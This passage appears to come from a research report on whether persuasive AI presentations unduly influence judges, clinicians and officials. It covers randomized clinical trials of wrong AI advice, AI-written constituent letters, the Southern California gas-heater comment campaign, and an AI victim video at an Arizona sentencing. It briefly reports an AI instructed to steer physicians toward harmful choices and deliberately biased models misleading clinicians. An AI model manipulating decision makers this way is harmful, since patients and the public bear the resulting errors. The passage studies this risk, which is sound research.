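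Experience made little difference in most of the tests. In the visa case, the gap between the father and the killer was 13 points among new judges and 16 among experienced ones. Bankruptcy judges showed a 20-point gap on a kind of question they may have decided hundreds of times. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, but judges in New York City's criminal court showed a 43-point gap. Only 36 of the Canadian specialists answered, so their result may be due to chance.

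Jurors have less training than judges, but they deliberate. Wistrich and colleagues describe the evidence on deliberation as mixed, with some studies finding that it helps mock juries disregard inadmissible testimony. Trial judges usually decide alone, but they may still be harder to sway. In their study of real American criminal trials, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel attributed about 20% of the disagreements between judge and jury to the jury's sympathies. This suggests that judges sometimes resist sympathies that move jurors, though most of the disagreements had other explanations.

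Appeals correct few errors of this kind. In 1990, American federal courts held about 20,000 trials, and appeals courts reversed only 30 verdicts because a judge had wrongly admitted or excluded evidence. The number is low partly because of good trial judging and partly because appeals courts don't reverse verdicts over harmless errors. But appeals courts also presume that a judge sitting without a jury ignored any improper evidence, and the 2005 experiments call into question whether judges can do this.

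Appellate judges may be less susceptible to emotion. When Wistrich and colleagues gave a version of the strip-search case to 60 Ohio appellate judges, a nun arrested at an antiwar protest did slightly worse than an armed robber. The difference could easily be due to chance, and some judges may have disliked the protest. But these figures make an advantage for the nun as large as the student's 34 points very unlikely.

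### From hypothetical cases to real sentences

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they could attribute differences in the rulings to the versions themselves, which is almost impossible with real cases. In the visa case, the 16-point gap implies that at least about one in six judges would have ruled differently for a different defendant. The gap doesn't show which judges those were, and many others may have been unaffected.

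The size of the effect in real courts is much less certain. The experiments used hypothetical cases, and judges might take more care when a ruling could send someone to prison. Wistrich and colleagues also chose extreme contrasts and offered only two possible rulings. A real judge could follow both the law and sympathy by convicting the dying accountant and suspending his sentence. But the effect could also be larger in court, because judges there see the defendant, who may weep, while the judges in the experiments only read a description. Archival research that Wistrich and colleagues cite offers some support for the drug-test result. It found that judges in real cases consider the seriousness of the crime when deciding whether to exclude evidence from a search.

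A field experiment gives reason to doubt that emotional material changes most criminal sentences. In *The Effects of Victim Impact Statements on Sentencing Decisions*, Robert Davis and Barbara Smith (1994) randomly assigned 293 crime victims in the Bronx to different procedures, so that the court received a written impact statement for some and not for others. The statements had no detectable effect on the sentences. Sentences depended on the charge and the defendant's record, and the harm to the victim made no difference once the researchers took these into account.

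This is better evidence about ordinary sentencing than any hypothetical case, because the sentences were real. But the statements were written summaries of interviews, which a busy court may have barely read. A judge can't skim a statement that a relative delivers in person or one played on video in court. To measure whether such statements unduly influence sentencing, researchers would need a matched-content comparison with judges.

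## Clinicians and persuasive AI advice

Doctors mostly encounter persuasive AI as advice with an explanation, and researchers can often check whether the advice was right. This makes medicine a good place to test premise 3, that training and role don't protect decision makers. Most participants in the trials below were practising clinicians. They usually worked on *vignettes*, short descriptions of patients whose diagnosis the researchers know, so nobody's health depended on their answers.

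### Automation bias and justified reliance

*Automation bias* is following a machine's advice when one's own evidence shows, or could have shown, that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the term for overlooking a problem because an automated system failed to flag it.

A doctor who relies on a system that is usually right isn't necessarily showing automation bias, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Suppose a system flags pneumonia in 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of 9. A doctor who put the chance of pneumonia at 50% before seeing the flag should raise it to 90%. But a doctor whose own examination put the chance at 5% should raise it to only about 32%, so confidently diagnosing pneumonia would give the flag too much weight.

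Most trials count how often doctors agree with wrong advice. This exaggerates the influence of the advice, because some doctors would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant analysed every conversation but showed its suggestions in only a random selection of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, and 38.8% matched it if they couldn't. About two thirds of the agreement might have happened anyway, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The assistant still helped overall, raising the proportion of consultations in which the doctor listed the right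 diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which physicians could have learned from their patients' results. An AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to an effective drug. Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. But the extra doses may have produced more recoveries in that group, which could partly explain why the physicians judged the drug more effective there.

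### Trials of wrong advice

Early trials mostly used systems that gave a label or a probability. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops include the loss of help from right advice, so they overstate the harm done by wrong advice.

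Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, avoided this problem by first testing clinicians without AI. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, from 13 US states, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), or 9.1 with an explanation. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patient didn't have.

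The explanation was a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. They were therefore evidence against the advice, and the researchers had expected clinicians to notice. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, although the interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes recoveries of more than half. Some clinicians may not have known how to read a heatmap, in which case the trial provides little evidence about explanations in plain words.

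Newer trials use language models, which can give reasons and answer questions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (8.3 to 19.7) after statistical adjustment.

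That average covers all six cases, so the drop on the three altered ones was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop would also have been larger if everyone had read the advice. But because no group worked without AI, part of the gap comes from help that the doctors with altered advice never received, as in the mammogram study.

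Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviews 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. The model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes. That proportion is worrying, although some clinicians might have written the same thing without the model. In 62% of all encounters, clinicians didn't change their notes after receiving advice.

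### When more right answers bring new mistakes

Persuasive advice can make doctors more accurate overall and still lead them to abandon more of their correct answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. The researchers asked 46 physicians who worked in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. The last row of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows what would have happened if every physician had accepted every CORA answer.

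| Use of CORA's advice | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing it | – | – | 70.8% |
| What physicians did | 110 | 23 | 82.6% |
| Accepting every answer | 171 | 48 | 87.5% |

A presentation persuasive enough to make physicians accept every answer would have raised accuracy by another five points, but it would also have roughly doubled the number of right answers they abandoned. Compared with what the physicians did, accepting every answer would have corrected 61 more mistakes and created 25 more. Patients would be worse off if each new mistake did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as each corrected one, as might happen if the physicians were confusing harmless rashes and CORA was missing melanomas. The new mistakes could also fall on one group of patients. For example, a model biased about age could raise overall accuracy while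 lowering it for people over 80.

The physicians seemed to rely heavily on citations. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A passage about the right disease can look supportive even if nothing in it supports the answer. But the physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had convinced them. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, and they call these estimates imprecise.

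Newer models strengthen the case for following the advice. CORA used Llama 4, a freely available model, in this experiment. In a separate test, GPT-5 answered about 93% of the larger set of questions correctly without any citations. As a system becomes more accurate, a doctor who disagrees with it will more often be wrong, and doctors will see fewer errors from which they could learn caution. Trials lag behind the newest models. Spitzer and colleagues' 2026 experiment, described below, used GPT-4, and the Spanish assistant used GPT-4o, so their error rates are a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

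### Changing the form of the advice

None of the results so far show whether presenting the same recommendation more persuasively changes what clinicians do. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, came close to testing this. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a mental health crisis line and asked them to send either medical help or the police. Some participants received advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction to call the police or a flag for risk of violence.

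The wording of the biased model's advice changed how closely clinicians followed it. An instruction to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.82 (1.81 to 4.4), while a flag had no detectable effect. With the instruction, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (1.06 to 2.25), but with the flag there was no detectable difference. The researchers had randomly assigned race to the same summaries, so nothing else in them justified the disparity.

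This is good evidence that wording matters, but flags also reduced the influence of good advice. With an unbiased model, an instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74 and a flag by 1.57. The two forms also differed slightly in content, because a flag identifies a risk without recommending a response.

Research on fluent reasoning has produced more mixed results. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians AI help with diagnosing skin conditions. The AI gave a prediction with a confidence level, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or a written explanation from a language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*).

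According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written explanations helped lay people most when the AI was right, improving their accuracy by about 13%, and hurt them most when the AI was wrong, reducing their accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. This is the clearest evidence against premise 3 in medicine, because lay people and physicians faced the same kind of task. However, physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

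Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to receive no AI advice or one of three forms of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI (5.3 to 19.2), while the other two forms made no clear difference. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed that diagnosis about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Those who saw a list followed it at least 63% of the time.

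GPT-4's accuracy varied with the form of its advice, from 80% with reasoning to 65% for the first diagnosis on the list, so these results don't establish that fluent reasoning helps doctors catch errors. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms were equally right or wrong, reasoning had no significant advantage. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the comparison leaves out many of the cases in which advice could have made a difference. The figures for following wrong advice are also hard to interpret, because the forms were wrong about different sets of patients, and radiologists may have been inclined to make some of those mistakes anyway.

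Length alone probably doesn't explain these results. The diagnosis by itself averaged 63 words, the list 209 and the reasoning 189, yet the two longer forms had very different effects. None of these trials varied only length. Longer explanations usually make more claims, and claim density was closely associated with persuasion in the political experiments.

It is still mostly an assumption that an AI's confident tone sways doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 clinicians interviewed worried about AI that is confidently wrong. Their worry may be justified, but interviews can't show whether a less confident version of the same answer would mislead fewer people.

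The effects of empathy and a human-like voice on clinicians are even less clear, because none of these trials varied either. The Spanish assistant listened to spoken consultations but gave its suggestions as text. A researcher could test the effect of voice cheaply by giving doctors the same recommendation as text on a screen and in a warm synthetic voice.

### Experience and training

More experienced doctors are often better at resisting wrong advice. In the mammogram study, the very experienced radiologists lost much less accuracy than the beginners, though they still lost a great deal. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who reported more experience relied less on AI, and that reliance increased under time pressure. Comparisons by experience are weaker evidence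 than randomized ones, because experienced doctors also differ from beginners in other ways, such as familiarity with computers.

Other studies found that expertise gave little or no protection. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, biased instructions influenced clinicians about as much as lay people. Expertise may help most when doctors can check advice against something they know well, and deciding whether to call the police isn't a typical medical judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supports this explanation, with evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. But in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that experience gave no clear protection to 225 physicians working in their own field. An AI instructed to steer them towards harmful options raised their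 rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%.

There is less evidence on training doctors in AI. Qazi and colleagues showed that wrong advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. They had no untrained group for comparison, so they could not measure how much the training helped, if at all.

### Rejecting good advice

Doctors also reject advice that would have made them right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed vignettes with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

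Newer trials show larger benefits, but doctors still don't make full use of the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 study by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians and AI together did not clearly beat AI alone. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They failed to adopt 61 correct answers from CORA that would have fixed their mistakes, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong.

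One explanation is *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust advice from a machine even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found it and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. But distrust of machines may not be the main problem in every setting. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought the source was AI or a human specialist. Some doctors who reject good advice may have too much confidence in their own first answer.

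Doctors may also pay little attention to AI in a busy clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial with real patients in which some specialists received a chatbot's report before the consultation. An analysis of the specialists' notes could not reliably identify which of them had received a report. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis could easily have missed a subtle influence on a few decisions.

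The law may push doctors to follow AI advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who expects to have to defend overruling AI in court might follow its advice without finding it persuasive, and the patient's record would look the same as if the doctor had been persuaded.

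## Legislators, regulators and other officials

Most policy questions have no known right answer, so researchers usually cannot check an official's vote as they can often check a doctor's diagnosis. AI presentations can reach an official as messages that seem to come from constituents, as emotional media from campaigners, or as analysis from staff and advisers. Researchers have run experiments only on the messages and the analysis, and none measured a vote on a real policy.

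### Letters from constituents who don't exist

Legislators use their mail partly to find out what voters care about. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe their 2020 experiment, which tested whether AI could pass for those voters. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote new letters based on these. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates for the two groups of emails.

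The reply rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters. There was almost no difference on gun control and health care, and the gap was about 4 points on the issues where GPT-3 did worse. Some letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one that presented "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father. Newer models make fewer mistakes like this, but legislators' offices may also have become more suspicious since 2020, so a repeat of the experiment could find a larger or smaller gap.

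The experiment shows that legislative offices treated AI letters much like human ones, but the replies aren't evidence that either kind persuaded anyone or changed a vote. A legislator can thank someone for a letter without agreeing with it, and an assistant can send a standard answer without showing the letter to the legislator.

The more serious problem is that letters become weaker evidence of public opinion when AI can write them quickly. Suppose an office receives 200 letters about a bill. If each one took somebody half an hour to write, the office would be much more likely to receive that many when many voters cared about the bill than when few did. But if a lobbyist can produce 200 letters in a minute, the office is about as likely to receive them either way, so their likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

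People faked public comments on a huge scale before language models could write convincing ones. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules, including about seven million from a single student's automated script. Only 6% were unique, which made the manipulation easy to detect, but a language model can word every letter differently. This strongly supports the part of premise 2 about cost, even if AI letters are no more persuasive than human ones.

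Forged letters, like the invented DNA report, can deceive officials without unduly influencing them. Being deceived becomes less of an excuse as officials learn how easy such letters are to produce. An official who knows this and still treats each letter as if someone had spent an evening writing it is giving the letters too much weight.

### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

The best-known case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff proposed two rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) describes them as relatively moderate. Manufacturers would have had to meet sales targets for zero-emission appliances, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% by 2036, or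 pay a charge on the extra gas appliances they sold. According to South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*, the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules on June 6, 2025.

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for such campaigns. Government Technology reprinted the Los Angeles Times investigation under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but nobody has established that AI wrote the emails or that they swayed the vote.

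Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, although the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. The agency never definitively concluded that AI wrote the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. It contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. At least three emails were therefore apparently sent without the named person's knowledge, but five replies are too few to tell us much about the other 20,000. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

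Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and Klink has said they made "a massive difference". The insiders know the agency well, but the staff don't vote, and Klink has an interest in advertising his success. The agency's spokeswoman said she couldn't comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

The result also has other good explanations. The day before the vote, a federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the board passed the rules, and LAist reports that some members cited the threat as one reason for voting no. Almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules, according to Klink. After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7 to 4 to consider less strict options, citing costs and electric grid capacity (Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes both votes). In the Orange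 County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, directors who opposed the rules credit the result to more than 250 people who "spoke out against" them. The Los Angeles Times counted about 250 participants at the meeting, some of whom supported the rules, so these directors seem to have overstated the opposition in the room, independently of the emails.

The board members' stated reasons don't rule out that the emails influenced them. The judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that had apparently affected their rulings, and politicians have even less reason to admit that a mass mailing influenced them. But there is no good evidence that the emails changed any votes, and they would have had to change two to reverse the outcome.

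CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so even if every message was genuine, only about 4% of those contacted sent one, or roughly 0.1% of the district's residents. Klink said the company had told him in advance, "these are the results that we guarantee". If a company can guarantee the number of messages before it asks anyone, that number is poor evidence of how many people object. Individual emails could still contain useful information, such as the cost of rewiring an old house.

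A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent the regional air regulator at least 85 letters about the regulator's rule on gas water heaters. A business group had paid the company. The letters were requests for more economic analysis, and in spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The recommendation is consistent with those requests, but staff might have wanted a delay anyway.

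A California bill introduced in February 2026 would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments, but the agencies would first have to identify them. If they can't, they may discount all comments, including those from people who took the time to write their own. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings. A campaign can't change the result of a poll of randomly chosen residents by sending more messages.

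### Recreated voices in calls to Congress

Emotional media is a different problem, because campaigners can be open about using AI and still hope that it moves people. On February 14, 2024, two gun control groups launched The Shotline, a website that sends AI-generated phone messages to members of Congress. Michigan Public's *Gun violence killed them. Now, their voices will lobby Congress* (2024) describes six messages, each in a synthetic version of the voice of someone killed by a gun. Visitors choose a message, enter a zip code and send the call. One message uses the voice of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and it says that his parents used AI to recreate his voice.

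His father, Manuel, says in KSL's *These 6 young people died by gun violence* that the family had campaigned for six years in almost every way they could think of, with little success. In Glimpse from the Globe's *AI is Resurrecting School Shooting Victims in Calls to Congress*, an intern on Capitol Hill recalls answering one of the calls and hearing the voice of Uzi Garcia, a fourth grader killed at Robb Elementary School in Texas. The intern was taken aback but noticed that something about the voice was off.

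There doesn't seem to be any evidence that the calls changed a legislator's position. The groups had sent about 2,000 by August 2024, according to GBH (2024), an average of fewer than four in six months for each of the 535 voting members of Congress. An intern may well answer the call, and the member may learn of it, if at all, only as part of a tally of calls about guns, without hearing the vivid recording. Playing the same recording at a committee hearing would be much more likely to move legislators.

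If a call did move a legislator, it could properly affect how much importance they gave to the harm of shootings. But a dead child's voice is not evidence that a particular law would prevent shootings, so it would not justify more confidence that background checks work.

### Advice inside government

Officials probably get more of their information from staff than from campaigners, and they are less likely to be on guard against what staff tell them. To test how people respond to algorithmic advice in a public-sector decision, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants in the Netherlands to assess teachers using a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, though they may have trusted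 both too much.

In a second experiment, participants made a different kind of error by following advice selectively, when it suited what they already believed. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, even though the teacher's ethnicity didn't make the prediction any more reliable. This was true whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

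Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants and found neither blind nor selective reliance. This counts against premise 3, but a scandal had recently exposed how Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and the researchers think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. Civil servants in a country without such a scandal might have behaved like the earlier participants.

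A study of military cadets allows a more direct comparison with lay people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from brief views. The cadets then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

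When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the AI had been extensively tested and 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested, while the public made almost no distinction between the two.

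This is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but not necessarily because of their training in judgment. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to follow a tested system, so some of what the researchers counted as automation bias in the public may have been sensible. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but each score came from only five pictures.

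Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to use because the published counts seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change. Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The researchers say the crew had rejected the ship computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

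Cadets are not yet officers, and identifying a wing shape in ten seconds is very different from deciding whether to approve a drug or start a war. The advice in both sets of experiments was also only a prediction or an identification, without an argument for it. Neither set tested what happens when a minister reads a well-written AI briefing and has to judge its reasons, perhaps without knowing which facts the system left out.

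### Whether voters can stand in for officials

Researchers don't seem to have tested AI argument on sitting politicians. The recent persuasion experiments, including those by Hackenburg and colleagues, recruited members of the public. One obstacle is the small number of politicians. An experiment with two equal groups would need roughly 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the advantage of video over a transcript. That is more than 40% of the state legislators whom Kreps and Kriner emailed, and very few of them would agree to take part. Detecting an effect as large as that of an open conversation with AI, 0.36 standard deviations, would require only about 240 participants.

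Real decisions are harder still to study. A regulator may vote on a major rule only once in several years, and a 13-member board is too small for an experimenter to learn much from showing a persuasive video to a random half of it. Legislators also often vote with their party regardless of their private views. A message could therefore change a legislator's mind without changing the vote, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

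Whether the public can stand in for officials in a study depends on the decision. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied security decisions using 9,000 ordinary adults. They argued that the public is often a good proxy for elites when theory gives no reason to expect a difference, and they saw no such reason for identifying aircraft. But West Point cadets later did the same task and followed wrong advice much less often than comparable members of the public. If the public is an unreliable guide to cadets on a simple visual task, it is probably a worse guide to how a finance minister reads a budget analysis.

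They also found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If officials follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could lead some of them to trust it more.

Voters' reactions are an especially poor guide to officials' reactions on well-known issues, because officials are constrained by their party. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income for their covert campaign partly because elected officials had paid it little attention, which left more room for persuasion. By the same reasoning, members of Congress with long public records on guns are among the hardest people to persuade, and The Shotline was aimed at them. A local official with no fixed view on a technical rule is a more promising target, and may have few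 staff to check what a lobbyist's AI has written.

Local councillors would be easier to study than national politicians because there are many more of them. Researchers could give councillors the same facts about a fictional planning dispute in either a plain memo or a polished AI presentation, then ask what they believe and how they would vote. Giving the same materials to members of the public would show whether holding office makes a difference.

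## A synthetic victim speaks at sentencing: State v. Horcasitas

The sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas is the best-documented case so far of an official making a grave decision about someone after watching an emotional AI video, though it is evidence about only one judge. The appeals court's reasons for vacating the sentence are at least as useful as the facts, because they depend more on who seemed to be speaking than on how moving the video was.

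### The hearing

On November 13, 2021, Horcasitas and Christopher Pelkey were waiting in their vehicles at a red light in Arizona. Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him, according to The Copper Courier. A jury found Horcasitas guilty in 2023, but a court threw out the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected his self-defence claim and convicted him of manslaughter, according to Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026).

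Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had trouble writing her victim impact statement. The victims' attorney told the family, "Try to bring him to life," she recalls in *Sister creates AI video of slain brother to address his killer* (2025), a Washington Post article reprinted in the AI Incident Database. Wales kept hearing in her head what her brother would say, so she wrote it as a script. Her husband made a video of a synthetic likeness of Pelkey speaking it.

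At the hearing on May 1, 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and the family played the video last, WBHM reports. The avatar began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also included genuine footage of Pelkey, described in the script as "a true representation" of who he was.

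Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He said he felt it was genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) reports that Lang told the family that although they were angry and had demanded the maximum sentence, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". He added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years.

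News reports differ on how far the ten-and-a-half-year sentence exceeded the prosecution's request. According to Bot Mutiny, whose account follows the appeals court's opinion, prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* cites a television station that put the sentence one year above the prosecution's request. Ten and a half years was the presumptive term, the standard sentence for the crime. It was also the longest sentence Lang could impose, because the state hadn't alleged any aggravating factors.

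The comparison with nine years leaves out Horcasitas's second guilty plea, to endangerment, for which Lang gave him more than two years. In Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, his lawyer Jason Lamm says the state wanted him to serve the two terms one after the other, but Lang let them run at the same time. Lang was harsher than the prosecution on manslaughter, but if the state wanted a similar term for endangerment, it asked for more than 11 years in total, and his sentence was more lenient overall.

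### The appeals court's reasoning

Horcasitas appealed the same day. On September 30, 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld his conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. They noted that no Arizona case had dealt with an AI-generated depiction of a victim used as victim impact evidence.

The judges first noted that the defence hadn't objected to the video at the hearing. Horcasitas's lawyers may have seen no reason to, since a forgiving victim usually helps the defendant. But their silence made the appeal harder, because when nobody objected at the time, Arizona's appeals courts look only for *fundamental error*. The defendant has to show that a mistake was grave enough to undermine the fairness of the proceeding and that it harmed him. If his lawyers had objected, the state would have had to show that any mistake was harmless.

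The judges then compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court case about a man sentenced to death for murdering a police officer in 2007. The photographs showed the officer's children at his grave, and the Supreme Court thought they came close to being unfairly prejudicial. The appeals judges wrote that the AI video "crossed that line". The photographs captured a real moment, while the video "does not reflect actual events", because Pelkey never recorded a message forgiving the man who shot him.

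Their main complaint was that the video presented Wales's belief about her brother as Pelkey speaking for himself. Wales believed that he would have forgiven Horcasitas, and a court can weigh that as a sister's belief. The judges said the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family thought Pelkey would have said and his own voice and opinions.

That is also why they thought no disclaimer could help. The avatar began by disclosing that AI had produced its face and voice, but a viewer could know this and still take the opinions to be Pelkey's, especially when the avatar then called the video a true representation of him. A better disclaimer would have been "Stacey Wales wrote these words, and her brother never said them." The ruling seems to reject that too, but it is harder to see why, because the judge would then have known exactly what he was watching. Lang's phrase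 "as you saw it" suggests that he knew this anyway.

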